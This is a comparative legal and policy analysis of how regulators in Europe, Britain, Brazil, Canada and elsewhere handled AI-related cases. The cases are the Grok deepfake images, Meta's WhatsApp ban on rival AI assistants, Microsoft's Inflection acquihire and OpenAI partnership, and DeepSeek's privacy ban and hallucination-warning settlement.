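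As in the ChatGPT case, the privacy commissioner could not order or fine the companies himself, and only the Federal Court could compel them. "And I can't force them to do it," he said of the suspension, according to Bryant in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. He considered halving the number far too little and wanted it close to zero.

Canada's commissioner may also have moved faster because his powers are weak. His recommendations are not binding, so he could rely largely on the companies' written answers and public reports, and did not need to settle how many images there were. Ofcom might have to defend a fine of hundreds of millions of pounds in court, so it has good reason to collect more evidence first. The Southeast Asian blocks were quick and had immediate effect, but rested on less evidence than either investigation.

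### What political attention explains

Public attention explains well why regulators opened cases so fast. Grok had been able to edit images on X since spring 2025, but almost all the responses began within a month of the early January reports. Ofcom opened its investigation nine days after Reuters described the "flood of nearly nude images". Ministers also pressed Ofcom publicly. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said she expected an update in "days, not weeks", and later that the public would not accept any delay.

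But the harm grew at the same time as the attention, so a regulator unaware of the press coverage might also have acted in January, though perhaps not on the same day as its counterparts or by starting with formal proceedings. Some regulators also had a head start because they were already investigating X. Canada's commissioner had been examining its use of personal data for AI training since February 2025, and the Commission had been examining its recommendation systems since December 2023.

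Attention explains the results much less well. It was intense in Britain, where the prime minister called the images "disgusting", and in Canada, but neither country blocked Grok. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 11 January that the government was not considering a ban of X. Members of the US Congress from both parties condemned the images, yet by mid-January no federal regulator had announced any action against X. The Justice Department said that it would prosecute people who make or possess child sexual abuse material, which puts the focus on users rather than the company. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, also focused on users, but other members of his government disagreed.

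The outcomes follow each authority's powers and procedures more closely than they follow attention. A government that could block a service by its own decision did so within days. A regulator that had to prove a failure of risk management was still trying to do so almost a year later. Another, which could only make recommendations, had published them by then. Attention could still have influenced whether governments used their blocking powers, as Trajano's reference to political incentives implies. India, for instance, demanded a report from X, while Indonesia blocked Grok.

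The attention also led governments to change the law. The British government sought powers to bring AI chatbots clearly within the Online Safety Act, according to CREATe, a research centre in Glasgow. In September Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. The EU's ban on AI undressing tools took effect in early December, before the Commission had reached a provisional view on whether X had broken the older law.

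### Pressure from Washington

The US government has tried to influence European enforcement. In January the State Department threatened Britain over Ofcom's investigation. (Trajano's account of the dispute refers to a British ban on Grok, but Britain never imposed one.) Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

The US and the EU disagree mainly about which government should police an American company. The US administration generally complains that European platform laws censor Americans and unfairly burden American companies. The Commission says the DSA applies to every large platform that Europeans use, wherever the company is based. When the images appeared, a Commission spokesperson called them illegal and said that the EU applies the law "very rigorously". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, also criticised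 them, calling them "unacceptable" and a clear violation of a law he had sponsored, though he said he was encouraged by X's response.

There is little evidence so far that the pressure has changed a verdict on Grok. The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, after the dispute with Britain had begun, and in December it issued preliminary findings against Meta, another American company. Ofcom kept the most serious part of its case when it narrowed the investigation. Pressure could still have delayed a decision or could reduce an eventual fine, and officials would be unlikely to admit it. The Commission usually works so slowly that a delay of several months would be hard to detect, so the size and timing of any penalty will be more informative than the wait so far.

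## WhatsApp and rival AI assistants: when regulators act before the case is decided

Competition regulators can order interim measures before they decide a case, and three authorities did so against Meta over one change to WhatsApp's terms. Italy issued its order 70 days after Meta announced the change, Brazil after 89 days and the European Commission after 237. By contrast, Ofcom and the European Commission cannot fine X over Grok's images until they have proved a breach.

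### What Meta changed

Companies use WhatsApp's application programming interface (API) to exchange messages with users through their own software. Online travel agents use it to talk to customers. AI companies also used it to let people chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke in WhatsApp.

On 15 October 2025 Meta published new terms that banned AI companies from the interface if AI was the main service they offered there. A shop could still hire an AI company to answer its customers' questions. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026), from Brazil's competition authority, CADE, reproduces the terms in full. They let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which products the ban covered. The ban applied immediately to new developers and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones. After that date, Meta AI would be the only general-purpose assistant on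 WhatsApp.

Competition law allows a company to dominate a market but not to abuse that position. Regulators suspected Meta of using its strength in messaging to win in AI assistants, where it faces serious rivals. In Brazil, the two companies that complained said 99 per cent of people with smartphones have WhatsApp. Gomes added that many Brazilian mobile plans do not count WhatsApp use towards the data allowance, so using an assistant inside WhatsApp costs less than using the same assistant in its own app.

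Even a dominant company can usually choose whom to deal with. The EU's courts traditionally treated refusing rivals access as abusive only if they could not do without it, and OpenAI would struggle to show that for ChatGPT, which has its own app. But in a 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice relaxed the requirement for platforms that a company built for others to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that WhatsApp's business interface is clearly such a platform. The European Commission reasoned similarly, describing the interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties". The Android Auto judgment arose from a case that Italy's competition authority had brought against Google, which may help explain why that authority was quick to see the problem with Meta's terms.

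### Meta's defence

Meta told CADE that it had never designed the interface for chatbots. It charges businesses for marketing messages, delivery updates and login codes, but not for customer service. When a user writes to a business, the business can reply for free for 24 hours, and each new message from the user restarts that period. Meta offers this because it expects the business to send paid messages too. Chatbots mostly sent free replies, so Meta carried most of their traffic without being paid. Meta also said that chatbots had overloaded its systems, citing three outages, and that chatbot makers could reach people through their own apps.

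Gomes was not persuaded by Meta's arguments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly promoted the idea of outside AI services on Meta's platforms. Meta had listed the outages without showing that chatbots caused them, and it had let existing chatbots stay for three months after announcing the ban, which suggested the danger was not urgent. No one had reported problems in Italy, where chatbots had stayed on WhatsApp. Gomes did not decide how much the companies depended on WhatsApp, because that required data from the market. The European Commission also rejected Meta's arguments about its systems and rivals' own apps, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

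Meta's point about cost is stronger than its point about overload. Meta had offered free replies to attract paying businesses, and a company that only runs a chatbot may never buy anything. But this supports charging chatbot companies rather than banning them, which Meta soon began to do.

### Italy

The Italian authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it. On 25 November it added the new terms to that case and started a procedure for interim measures, giving Meta a week to respond in writing. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025), it then heard the parties and ordered Meta to suspend the terms immediately. It announced the order, which covered only effects in Italy, on 24 December, three weeks before the ban was due to take full effect.

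Meta complied by exempting WhatsApp users with Italian phone numbers from the ban. It then said it would charge chatbot companies to operate there, at about five euro cents a message according to press reports that Gomes cites. At that price, sending one user ten replies a day would cost a company about €15 a month, a lot for a service that many people use for free.

No Italian court appears to have ruled on the order.

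### Brazil

The companies behind Luzia and Zapia, two assistants that most of their Brazilian users reach through WhatsApp, complained to CADE on 21 November 2025. On 12 January, CADE's investigating arm, the General Superintendence, ordered Meta to suspend the ban. It threatened a daily fine of 250,000 reais for disobedience and forbade any new terms that would have similar effects, even indirectly.

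Meta reported four days later that it was complying, but appealed to CADE's tribunal on 19 January. Such an appeal does not suspend an order, so Meta also went to a federal court in Brasília. On 22 January the court suspended the order with retroactive effect until the tribunal could rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure*.

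Araujo and Martins (2026), in *Boletim PFE/Cade*, summarise the arguments in court. Meta said that CADE had intervened abusively, had not given proper reasons and had put the interface at risk. CADE's lawyers replied that WhatsApp controls infrastructure that rivals need and that Meta had changed the conditions on its own. On 3 March the judge, Adverci Rates Mendes de Abreu, lifted the suspension of CADE's order after concluding on re-examination that the order was proportionate and that courts should defer to CADE's specialised judgment.

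The tribunal unanimously upheld the order on 4 March and gave Meta five days to comply. Meta let chatbots back in but charged them from 11 March. Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil* (2026) puts the price at $0.0625 for each message that does not follow one of Meta's templates. Meta argued that the order banned excluding chatbots but not charging them, and that the fee was reasonable. In a decision announced on 23 April, the tribunal unanimously disagreed. CADE held that chatbots must be able to operate as before, without extra charges, and that the daily fine would continue until Meta fully complied.

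### The European Commission

The European Commission opened its case on 4 December 2025, 50 days after Meta published the terms. The Californian developer of Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish company had complained, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The case covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, where the national authority was already acting.

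The Commission has given two dates for its first formal objections to Meta, 9 February and 6 March. The earlier date must be right, because Meta replied to the objections on 2 March. *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (European Commission, 2026) was published on 9 February, and a later press release repeats that date. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) gives 6 March.

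On 4 March Meta replaced its ban on rival assistants with a fee for access. The Commission's objections had addressed the ban, so on 15 April it sent supplementary objections, taking the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect. It also extended the case to Italy that day in cooperation with the Italian authority, according to the European Commission's *WhatsApp soll zugänglich bleiben für KI-Assistenten anderer Anbieter* (2026). PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports that a hearing followed on 5 May.

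On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the WhatsApp terms that applied to rival AI assistants before 15 October 2025, including free access (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. No judgment had been reported by early December.

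### Counting the days

For Italy and the Commission, the start date below is the day the authority opened its procedure on the new terms. For Brazil it is the day of the complaint.

| Authority | Start | Order | Days from Meta's announcement | Days from start | Timing against the full ban on 15 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 25 November 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 70 | 29 | 22 days before |
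| Brazil | 21 November 2025 | 12 January 2026 | 89 | 52 | 3 days before |
| European Commission | 4 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 237 | 187 | 145 days after |

Italy and Brazil acted in time to keep existing assistants on WhatsApp, while the Commission had to bring them back. Brazil's lead was smaller in practice than the table suggests, because its order was suspended from 22 January to 3 March.

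### The three legal tests

| Question | Italy | Brazil | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 14-bis of Law 287/1990 | Article 84 of Law 12.529/2011 | Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 |
| How strong must the case be? | The conduct appears to be an abuse | There are signs of an infringement | There is an infringement "at first sight" |
| What harm must threaten? | Serious and irreparable harm to competition | Harm to the market that is irreparable or difficult to repair, or a risk that the final decision will come too late to work | Serious and irreparable harm to competition |
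| Why can it not wait? | The harm may occur during the investigation | Delay is dangerous, and the order would not do more damage than it prevents | Protection is urgently needed |
| How did Meta put its case? | Written arguments, then a hearing | Written arguments before the order; an appeal with oral argument afterwards | Written objections, access to the file, a written reply and a hearing, with new objections when the policy changed |

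The Italian and EU tests are almost identical, and both authorities were applying the same EU ban on abuse of dominance, so the wording of the law cannot explain why Italy took 70 days and the Commission 237. Italy had a head start because it was already investigating Meta AI, and its procedure was much shorter. The Commission spent 67 days preparing its first objections and another 120 hearing Meta, dealing with the new fee and making the order.

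Brazil's test is easier to meet because the harm need only be difficult to repair. Lawyers there call the two main conditions *fumus boni iuris*, a plausible legal case, and *periculum in mora*, danger in delay. CADE is still selective. Gomes's staff found that it had granted interim measures in 26 of the 80 cases where someone had asked for them. The Commission is far more reluctant and has used its power only twice since the current rules took effect in 2004. The first order, against the chipmaker Broadcom, was in 2019.

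The researcher Carla Farinhas attributes this partly to the Commission's move towards detailed economic analysis of a practice's effects as the current rules came in. That made it less inclined to intervene early, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. The courts had also given it a reason to be careful in 2001, when they suspended an interim order against IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* discusses that precedent.

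Gomes also drew on a rule of thumb that Juliette Caminade proposed in a note for the OECD. Under this rule, a regulator should act when it expects more irreparable harm from doing nothing than from a wrong order. If *p* is the probability that the conduct is illegal, *H* the harm from waiting and *C* the harm from a wrong order, this means acting when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If waiting would do four times as much harm as a wrong order, the regulator should act when the probability that the conduct is illegal is above 20 per cent.

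Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the rule implies that an authority whose cases take years has more reason to make interim orders than a quick one, because the harm from waiting grows with the length of the investigation. The Commission's cases take years, yet it has rarely made interim orders.

### Authorities that stayed out

The Commission's case removed the power of other EU countries' competition authorities to act on the matter, so their silence does not show that they disagreed. Outside Europe and Brazil, no competition authority appears to have ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI assistants, even in India, the only country with more WhatsApp users than Brazil. An authority that did not act may have decided that the policy was lawful, received no complaint or had other priorities.

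Meta could limit its compliance to what each authority had ordered. WhatsApp accounts are tied to phone numbers, so Meta, unlike Clearview, could easily tell one country's users from another's. A country whose regulator did nothing therefore could not rely on Italy's order to protect its users.

### What the delay cost

In the European Economic Area outside Italy, Meta excluded rival assistants for 48 days, from 15 January to 4 March. For the next 97 days it admitted them at a price that Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, called "not economically sustainable for competitors". Chan (2026) points out in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that she gave no figures to support this.

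The Italian authority thought that even a short exclusion could do lasting damage, because use of AI assistants was growing very fast and Meta alone would have been able to reach WhatsApp's enormous user base and use that access to improve its models. The damage was probably unequal, though, because ChatGPT was already well known and had its own app, while smaller assistants such as Luzia and Zapia relied much more on WhatsApp. Meta softened the ban by letting excluded chatbots send an automatic reply for three months that directed people to their other services, where it argued they had already built large audiences.

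Rival assistants were never banned in Italy. If they kept many more users there than in France or Spain between January and March, the ban probably did real damage. No one appears to have published this comparison.

### What the longer procedure protected

The extra steps let Meta read the Commission's evidence, reply in writing and argue at a hearing before the order took effect. In Brazil, Meta complained that the General Superintendence had ignored its defence. Gomes replied that a preliminary decision did not require a deeper analysis. Meta had to wait until after the order for a full hearing of its objections.

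The Commission's longer procedure also produced a clearer order. Meta introduced its fee in March, so the Commission could rule on it before making the order, which expressly required free access. An order in February would have targeted the ban and might have started the same argument over charging that Brazil had. But Brazil settled that argument 47 days before the Commission made any order, when CADE announced that the fee broke CADE's own order. That announcement came 190 days after Meta had published the terms. The Italian and Brazilian experience suggests that an authority can act early and deal with a company's workaround later.

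The Commission's main advantage is the size of its penalties. It can fine Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover for disobeying the order, and add daily payments of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. Those payments could exceed $20 million a day, compared with roughly $50,000 in Brazil. A company that would rather pay the Brazilian fine than give up its fee has much more reason to obey the Commission.

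The strongest objection to the order is that it requires Meta to carry the traffic of firms as large as OpenAI for free. Meta called it "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". If Meta wins the case in 2029, it is unlikely to recover the lost fees. The Commission chose the old terms because they were the simplest way to preserve the market as it was, and an authority that is still gathering evidence is badly placed to set a fair price. But those terms were designed for businesses that also pay for other messages. Gomes asked CADE's investigators to study paid access and its effects on the market, so the final decisions may still allow Meta to charge a lower fee.

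## Microsoft and Inflection: whether an AI hiring deal counts as a merger

Competition authorities could examine Meta's WhatsApp terms because those terms affected their markets. To review a merger, an authority must also show that the deal counts as a merger under its law and meets thresholds, usually for size. Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection AI did not fit these rules well, because Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. Britain's authority reviewed the deal and approved it. The European Commission and Germany's authority considered it a merger but had no power to review it.

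### What Microsoft acquired

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 and released its free chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. They promoted Pi as an emotionally intelligent companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI division and Simonyan as the division's chief scientist.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the other terms, with the prices removed, in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased a line of credit to Inflection and promised temporary engineering support. Inflection kept Pi and turned to selling AI to businesses.

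Lawyers call such a deal an "acquihire". WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains that the buyer takes a start-up's key staff and technology without buying the company. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for the rest of Inflection because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want the users or brand of Inflection's chatbot, Pi.

| Authority | Date of outcome | Was it a merger? | Could the authority review it? | Did it harm competition? |
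|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA (Britain) | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Commission | 18 September 2024 | Yes | No | No decision |
| Bundeskartellamt (Germany) | 29 November 2024 | Yes | No | No decision |
| Federal Trade Commission (United States) | None published | No published view | No published view | No published view |

### Britain: when a team is a business

In British law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" stop being distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so it need not be a company. The difficulty is telling a business from a collection of things anyone could buy. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court said a buyer has not acquired an enterprise if it gets no more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment separately.

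Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. It said Inflection's employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues accepted theirs. It also said the licence only protected them from lawsuits for using what they knew, and that Inflection still owned its products and decided their future.

The CMA replied that Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how, established projects and habits of working together, and that the team continued to develop consumer AI products inside Microsoft. AI products quickly become obsolete, so the CMA regarded the people who develop them as the core of the business. It held that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

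Microsoft's argument has some force, since AI companies constantly recruit from each other and the CMA set no number of employees at which recruitment becomes a merger. But an ordinary recruiter does not pay the previous employer's shareholders for their consent. Microsoft's job offers were conditional on that agreement, which makes it hard to see them as separate hires.

The deal then had to meet one of two thresholds. The turnover test depends on how much the acquired business sells in the UK, and Inflection sold too little. The share of supply test is easier to meet. It requires the merged businesses to supply together at least 25 per cent of some kind of goods or services in the UK, and the merger to increase that share. The CMA has wide discretion over how to define the goods or services and measure the share.

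The CMA measured market shares by British visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60 to 70 per cent, of which Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed no more than 5 percentage points. The total included ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Without ChatGPT, the deal would probably have failed the share of supply test.

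The CMA also had to act within four months of the deal becoming public. It met an extended deadline of 20 September partly because the four-month period was paused from 9 May to 12 June, when the companies failed to comply with its demands for information.

### The European Commission and the Illumina ruling

The European Commission (2024) also considered the deal a merger, despite its form. In its statement of 18 September 2024, it concluded that Microsoft had taken over everything needed to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and it called this a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger. But the deal did not reach the EU's notification thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state.

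The Commission's remaining option was Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine a merger that is too small for the EU rules but threatens competition on their territory. According to *Illumina & GRAIL v/ Commission*, by the Commission official Schwager (2024), a 2016 evaluation found that purchases of innovative start-ups with little or no turnover could escape review. In September 2020 the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, announced a new approach to referrals to deal with this gap, and the Commission began to use Article 22 more widely.

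The first major dispute over the approach concerned Illumina, an American genetics company that was buying Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer. Grail had no turnover worldwide, so the deal reached neither the EU thresholds nor any national ones. The Commission invited referrals anyway. France made one, and five other countries joined it. In July 2022, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decisions to accept the referrals.

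On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the decisions. It held that a country cannot refer a merger that it lacks the power to review under its own law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), thresholds are an important guarantee of legal certainty, because companies must be able to work out easily which authority, if any, will examine their deal. By then Illumina had already sold Grail after an American court ruling (Stibbe, *Killing three birds with one stone*).

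The ruling ended the Inflection case within about two weeks. In July 2024 the Commission had invited member states to refer the deal, and seven had done so. All seven withdrew their requests before the Commission's deadline of 19 September, so it made no decision. Its view that the deal was a merger appears only in a public statement, and no court has reviewed it.

The Dutch competition authority (ACM) was one of the seven. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, it asked for a "call-in power" to examine selected deals below its thresholds and refer them to Brussels. The Court's argument about certainty is convincing for companies that want to know the rules before they sign, but a turnover threshold will still miss a start-up whose value lies in what it may sell later. A call-in power would catch some of these deals but make the rules somewhat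 less certain.

### Germany: a high price but few users

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, took up the question after the Commission dropped it. It also found that the hiring, financing and licensing together amounted to a takeover. Germany's deal-value threshold, which is meant for valuable companies with low sales, applies when the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft had paid more than that, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), but Pi had too few German users to meet the second condition, so the authority closed the case.

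Britain and Germany reached opposite results on jurisdiction even though Pi was a minor product in both countries. The British test combines the buyer's share with the target's, so a very small target can qualify if the buyer is large. The German test depends on what the target itself does in Germany. This difference comes from legal doctrine, since each country's thresholds determine which deals its law covers. The collapse of the Commission's case is better classed as procedural posture, because the Illumina ruling changed who could decide.

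The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, has suggested lowering the price threshold to €300 million and counting a target's possible future activities in Germany, according to LexBlog. Only the second change could have brought the Inflection deal under German merger control, because the deal's price was already above the existing threshold.

### Only one authority ruled on harm

European authorities agreed that the deal was a merger but disagreed on whether they could review it. They did not disagree on whether it harmed competition, mainly because only the CMA answered that question.

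The CMA considered whether Microsoft might have weakened competition by removing a rival in consumer chatbots or in foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which chatbots run. It found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and had failed to increase or keep them. Competitors did not see Pi's emotional intelligence as a threat and could easily copy its features if consumers came to value them. None of the potential business customers that had tried Inflection's model found anything that made it more attractive than established alternatives. The CMA concluded that there was no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition and did not order a longer investigation.

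Other authorities had been more worried. The Commission believed in July that the deal met the conditions for a referral, which include a threat to competition. The Dutch authority feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative newcomer, and wrote that Pi's success had brought Inflection substantial growth in users. The British account is more reliable on this point, because the CMA had read both companies' internal documents and questioned their rivals, while the Dutch authority was explaining why it had wanted an investigation. A full EU review might well have ended in approval too, but the EU lost the chance to find out and to set a precedent for larger deals.

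### OpenAI: influence without control

The CMA had counted ChatGPT towards Microsoft's share, but six months later it decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The two positions are compatible. British law recognises three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, actual control of its policy, and legal control through ownership. The CMA can review each move to a higher level, normally within four months.

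Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion by 2025. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA did not investigate when Microsoft acquired that influence because OpenAI was then selling nothing in Britain, and by the time ChatGPT made OpenAI important, the deadline had long passed. The CMA could now investigate only if Microsoft later moved from influence to control.

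The CMA thought such a move might have happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. In between, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (CMA, 2023) records that the CMA asked for comments on 8 December 2023 but did not formally open its inquiry until 4 March 2025, one day before announcing the result.

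The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft could not appoint directors, and in January 2025 it loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

The law firm Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the inquiry. But OpenAI also needed more computing power than its existing arrangement provided, which would explain the January change even without pressure from the regulator. If the inquiry contributed, it affected the partnership even though the CMA never established that it had the power to review the deal.

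The campaign group Foxglove attributed the decision to politics. About six weeks earlier, the British government had replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, as heise online's *Microsoft & OpenAI* reports. The timing gives this claim some support, but the CMA had already cleared the Inflection deal under Bokkerink, and the Bundeskartellamt had reached a similar result on OpenAI in 2023.

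In Germany, gaining competitively significant influence over another company counts as a merger, whereas EU law requires control. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* explains that Microsoft had gained that influence by 2021, but that OpenAI had no substantial activity in Germany until 2023. Once OpenAI had substantial activity there, the Bundeskartellamt found no new increase in influence to review. It closed the case on 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI dismissed Altman, and said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

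### American scrutiny and later deals

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify American authorities of acquisitions above certain values before completing them. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid this requirement, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. The agency could have sought a fine or a suspension of the deal. Microsoft told GeekWire that it was confident it had met its reporting obligations. The FTC does not appear to have announced an outcome.

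In January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). He gave no general rule for when hiring becomes an acquisition, but said the agency might issue guidance. A month later, the law firm Mintz (2026) wrote that American agencies and courts had said little about such AI deals. Companies have therefore had to judge for themselves whether to notify regulators.

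Such deals have become much larger. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and to hire its founder, Jonathan Ross. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, cited the agreement when they urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let technology companies avoid merger review.

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust rules. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, values the deal at $17 billion. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, two former Groq shareholders have also sued the company's directors in Delaware, alleging that the directors handed over its technology and engineers without a shareholder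 vote. The shareholders value the deal at about $20 billion. With sums this large, the main question in the US is likely to be whether the licence and the hiring together amount to an acquisition, as the European authorities decided they did for Inflection.

Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more permissive US approach to technology mergers in the first half of the year, when a federal court also struck down expanded merger notification rules.

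In the EU, the Commission can still accept referrals from Luxembourg, which has no merger control. The General Court confirmed this in a case about drinks distribution, according to the European Commission's *Brasserie Nationale and Munhowen v Commission*. Luxembourg would have to show that a deal threatened competition on its territory. Under a 2023 ruling that Stibbe discusses, national authorities may also be able to treat a merger below the thresholds as an abuse of dominance, but only if the buyer already dominates a market.

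The Commission adopted new EU merger guidelines in December 2026, and they will apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027. They include its first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival's unfinished product to shut it down, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). The guidelines cover how the Commission assesses harm once it has a case, so they would not have given it the power to review the Inflection deal.

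## Consumer law: DeepSeek's error warnings and the price of Microsoft Copilot

Merger authorities had to ask whether they could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Consumer authorities seldom have that problem, because nearly every company that serves the public in a country must follow that country's rules on misleading information. Yet they also reach different verdicts on the same conduct. When Microsoft raised the price of its office software to pay for Copilot, its AI assistant, Australia's consumer regulator sued, while New Zealand's sent a letter. In Italy, one authority banned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and another settled with it in the same year.

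### The Italian ban on DeepSeek

Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its worldwide release in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the company how it handled personal data and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

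The Garante checked these statements on 30 January, according to its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The app had indeed gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked in Italy. Cyberattacks were slowing new registrations, but existing users could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy, which is enough to bring a foreign company under the GDPR. That day it prohibited DeepSeek from processing the data of anyone in Italy, with immediate effect. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante called the company's reply wholly insufficient.

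DeepSeek's denial had some basis. Under the GDPR's preamble, a website does not count as an offer to Europeans merely because they can reach it, and the Garante itself complained that the privacy policy existed only in English, which suggests that DeepSeek was not seeking Italian customers. The better evidence against DeepSeek is that it had to remove its app from the Italian app stores, which means it had been offering the app there.

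The Garante found several breaches besides the failure to cooperate. DeepSeek's privacy policy did not give a legal basis for each use of data, which also made it harder for people to exercise their rights. The company kept the data in China and had not appointed a representative in the EU. Unusually, the Garante called the restriction "definitive" but imposed it urgently, at the start of an investigation. It could act alone because DeepSeek has no lead authority in the EU.

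### The settlement over false answers

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. On 2 April 2025, two months after the ban, it opened a case against DeepSeek over hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots present as fact. It suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users of them in a "sufficiently clear, immediate and intelligible" way, according to *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), a document from Italy's communications authority, AGCOM. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, a summary from a network of advertising lawyers, reports that DeepSeek had shown only a generic notice that users were dealing with an AI system.

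This time DeepSeek took part. According to AGCM's decision, it asked to see the file on 27 August, offered commitments on 15 September and attended a hearing the next day. It improved the offer twice, in September and November. The company, which had earlier denied doing business in Italy, submitted the proposal through the Milan office of the law firm Fieldfisher (DeepSeek, 2025).

AGCM accepted DeepSeek's commitments on 16 December 2025, 258 days after opening the case, and made no finding of a breach. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), DeepSeek must show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and tell people before they register to verify the answers. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations, while acknowledging that nobody can yet prevent them entirely. Companies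 had 120 days to comply before they risked fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

If DeepSeek had fully obeyed the Garante's ban, it would have had no Italian users left to warn. AGCM's case makes sense only if people in Italy were still using the chatbot, which suggests that the ban had limited practical effect.

### Why one authority banned and the other settled

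The authorities were enforcing different laws, and one suspected breach was easier to fix than the other. DeepSeek could fix a poor warning by rewriting it. To satisfy the Garante, it would have had to accept that the GDPR applied, appoint a representative, give a legal basis for each use of data and resolve the problem of storing data in China. Some of these steps are paperwork, but the last might have required DeepSeek to run the service differently for Europeans.

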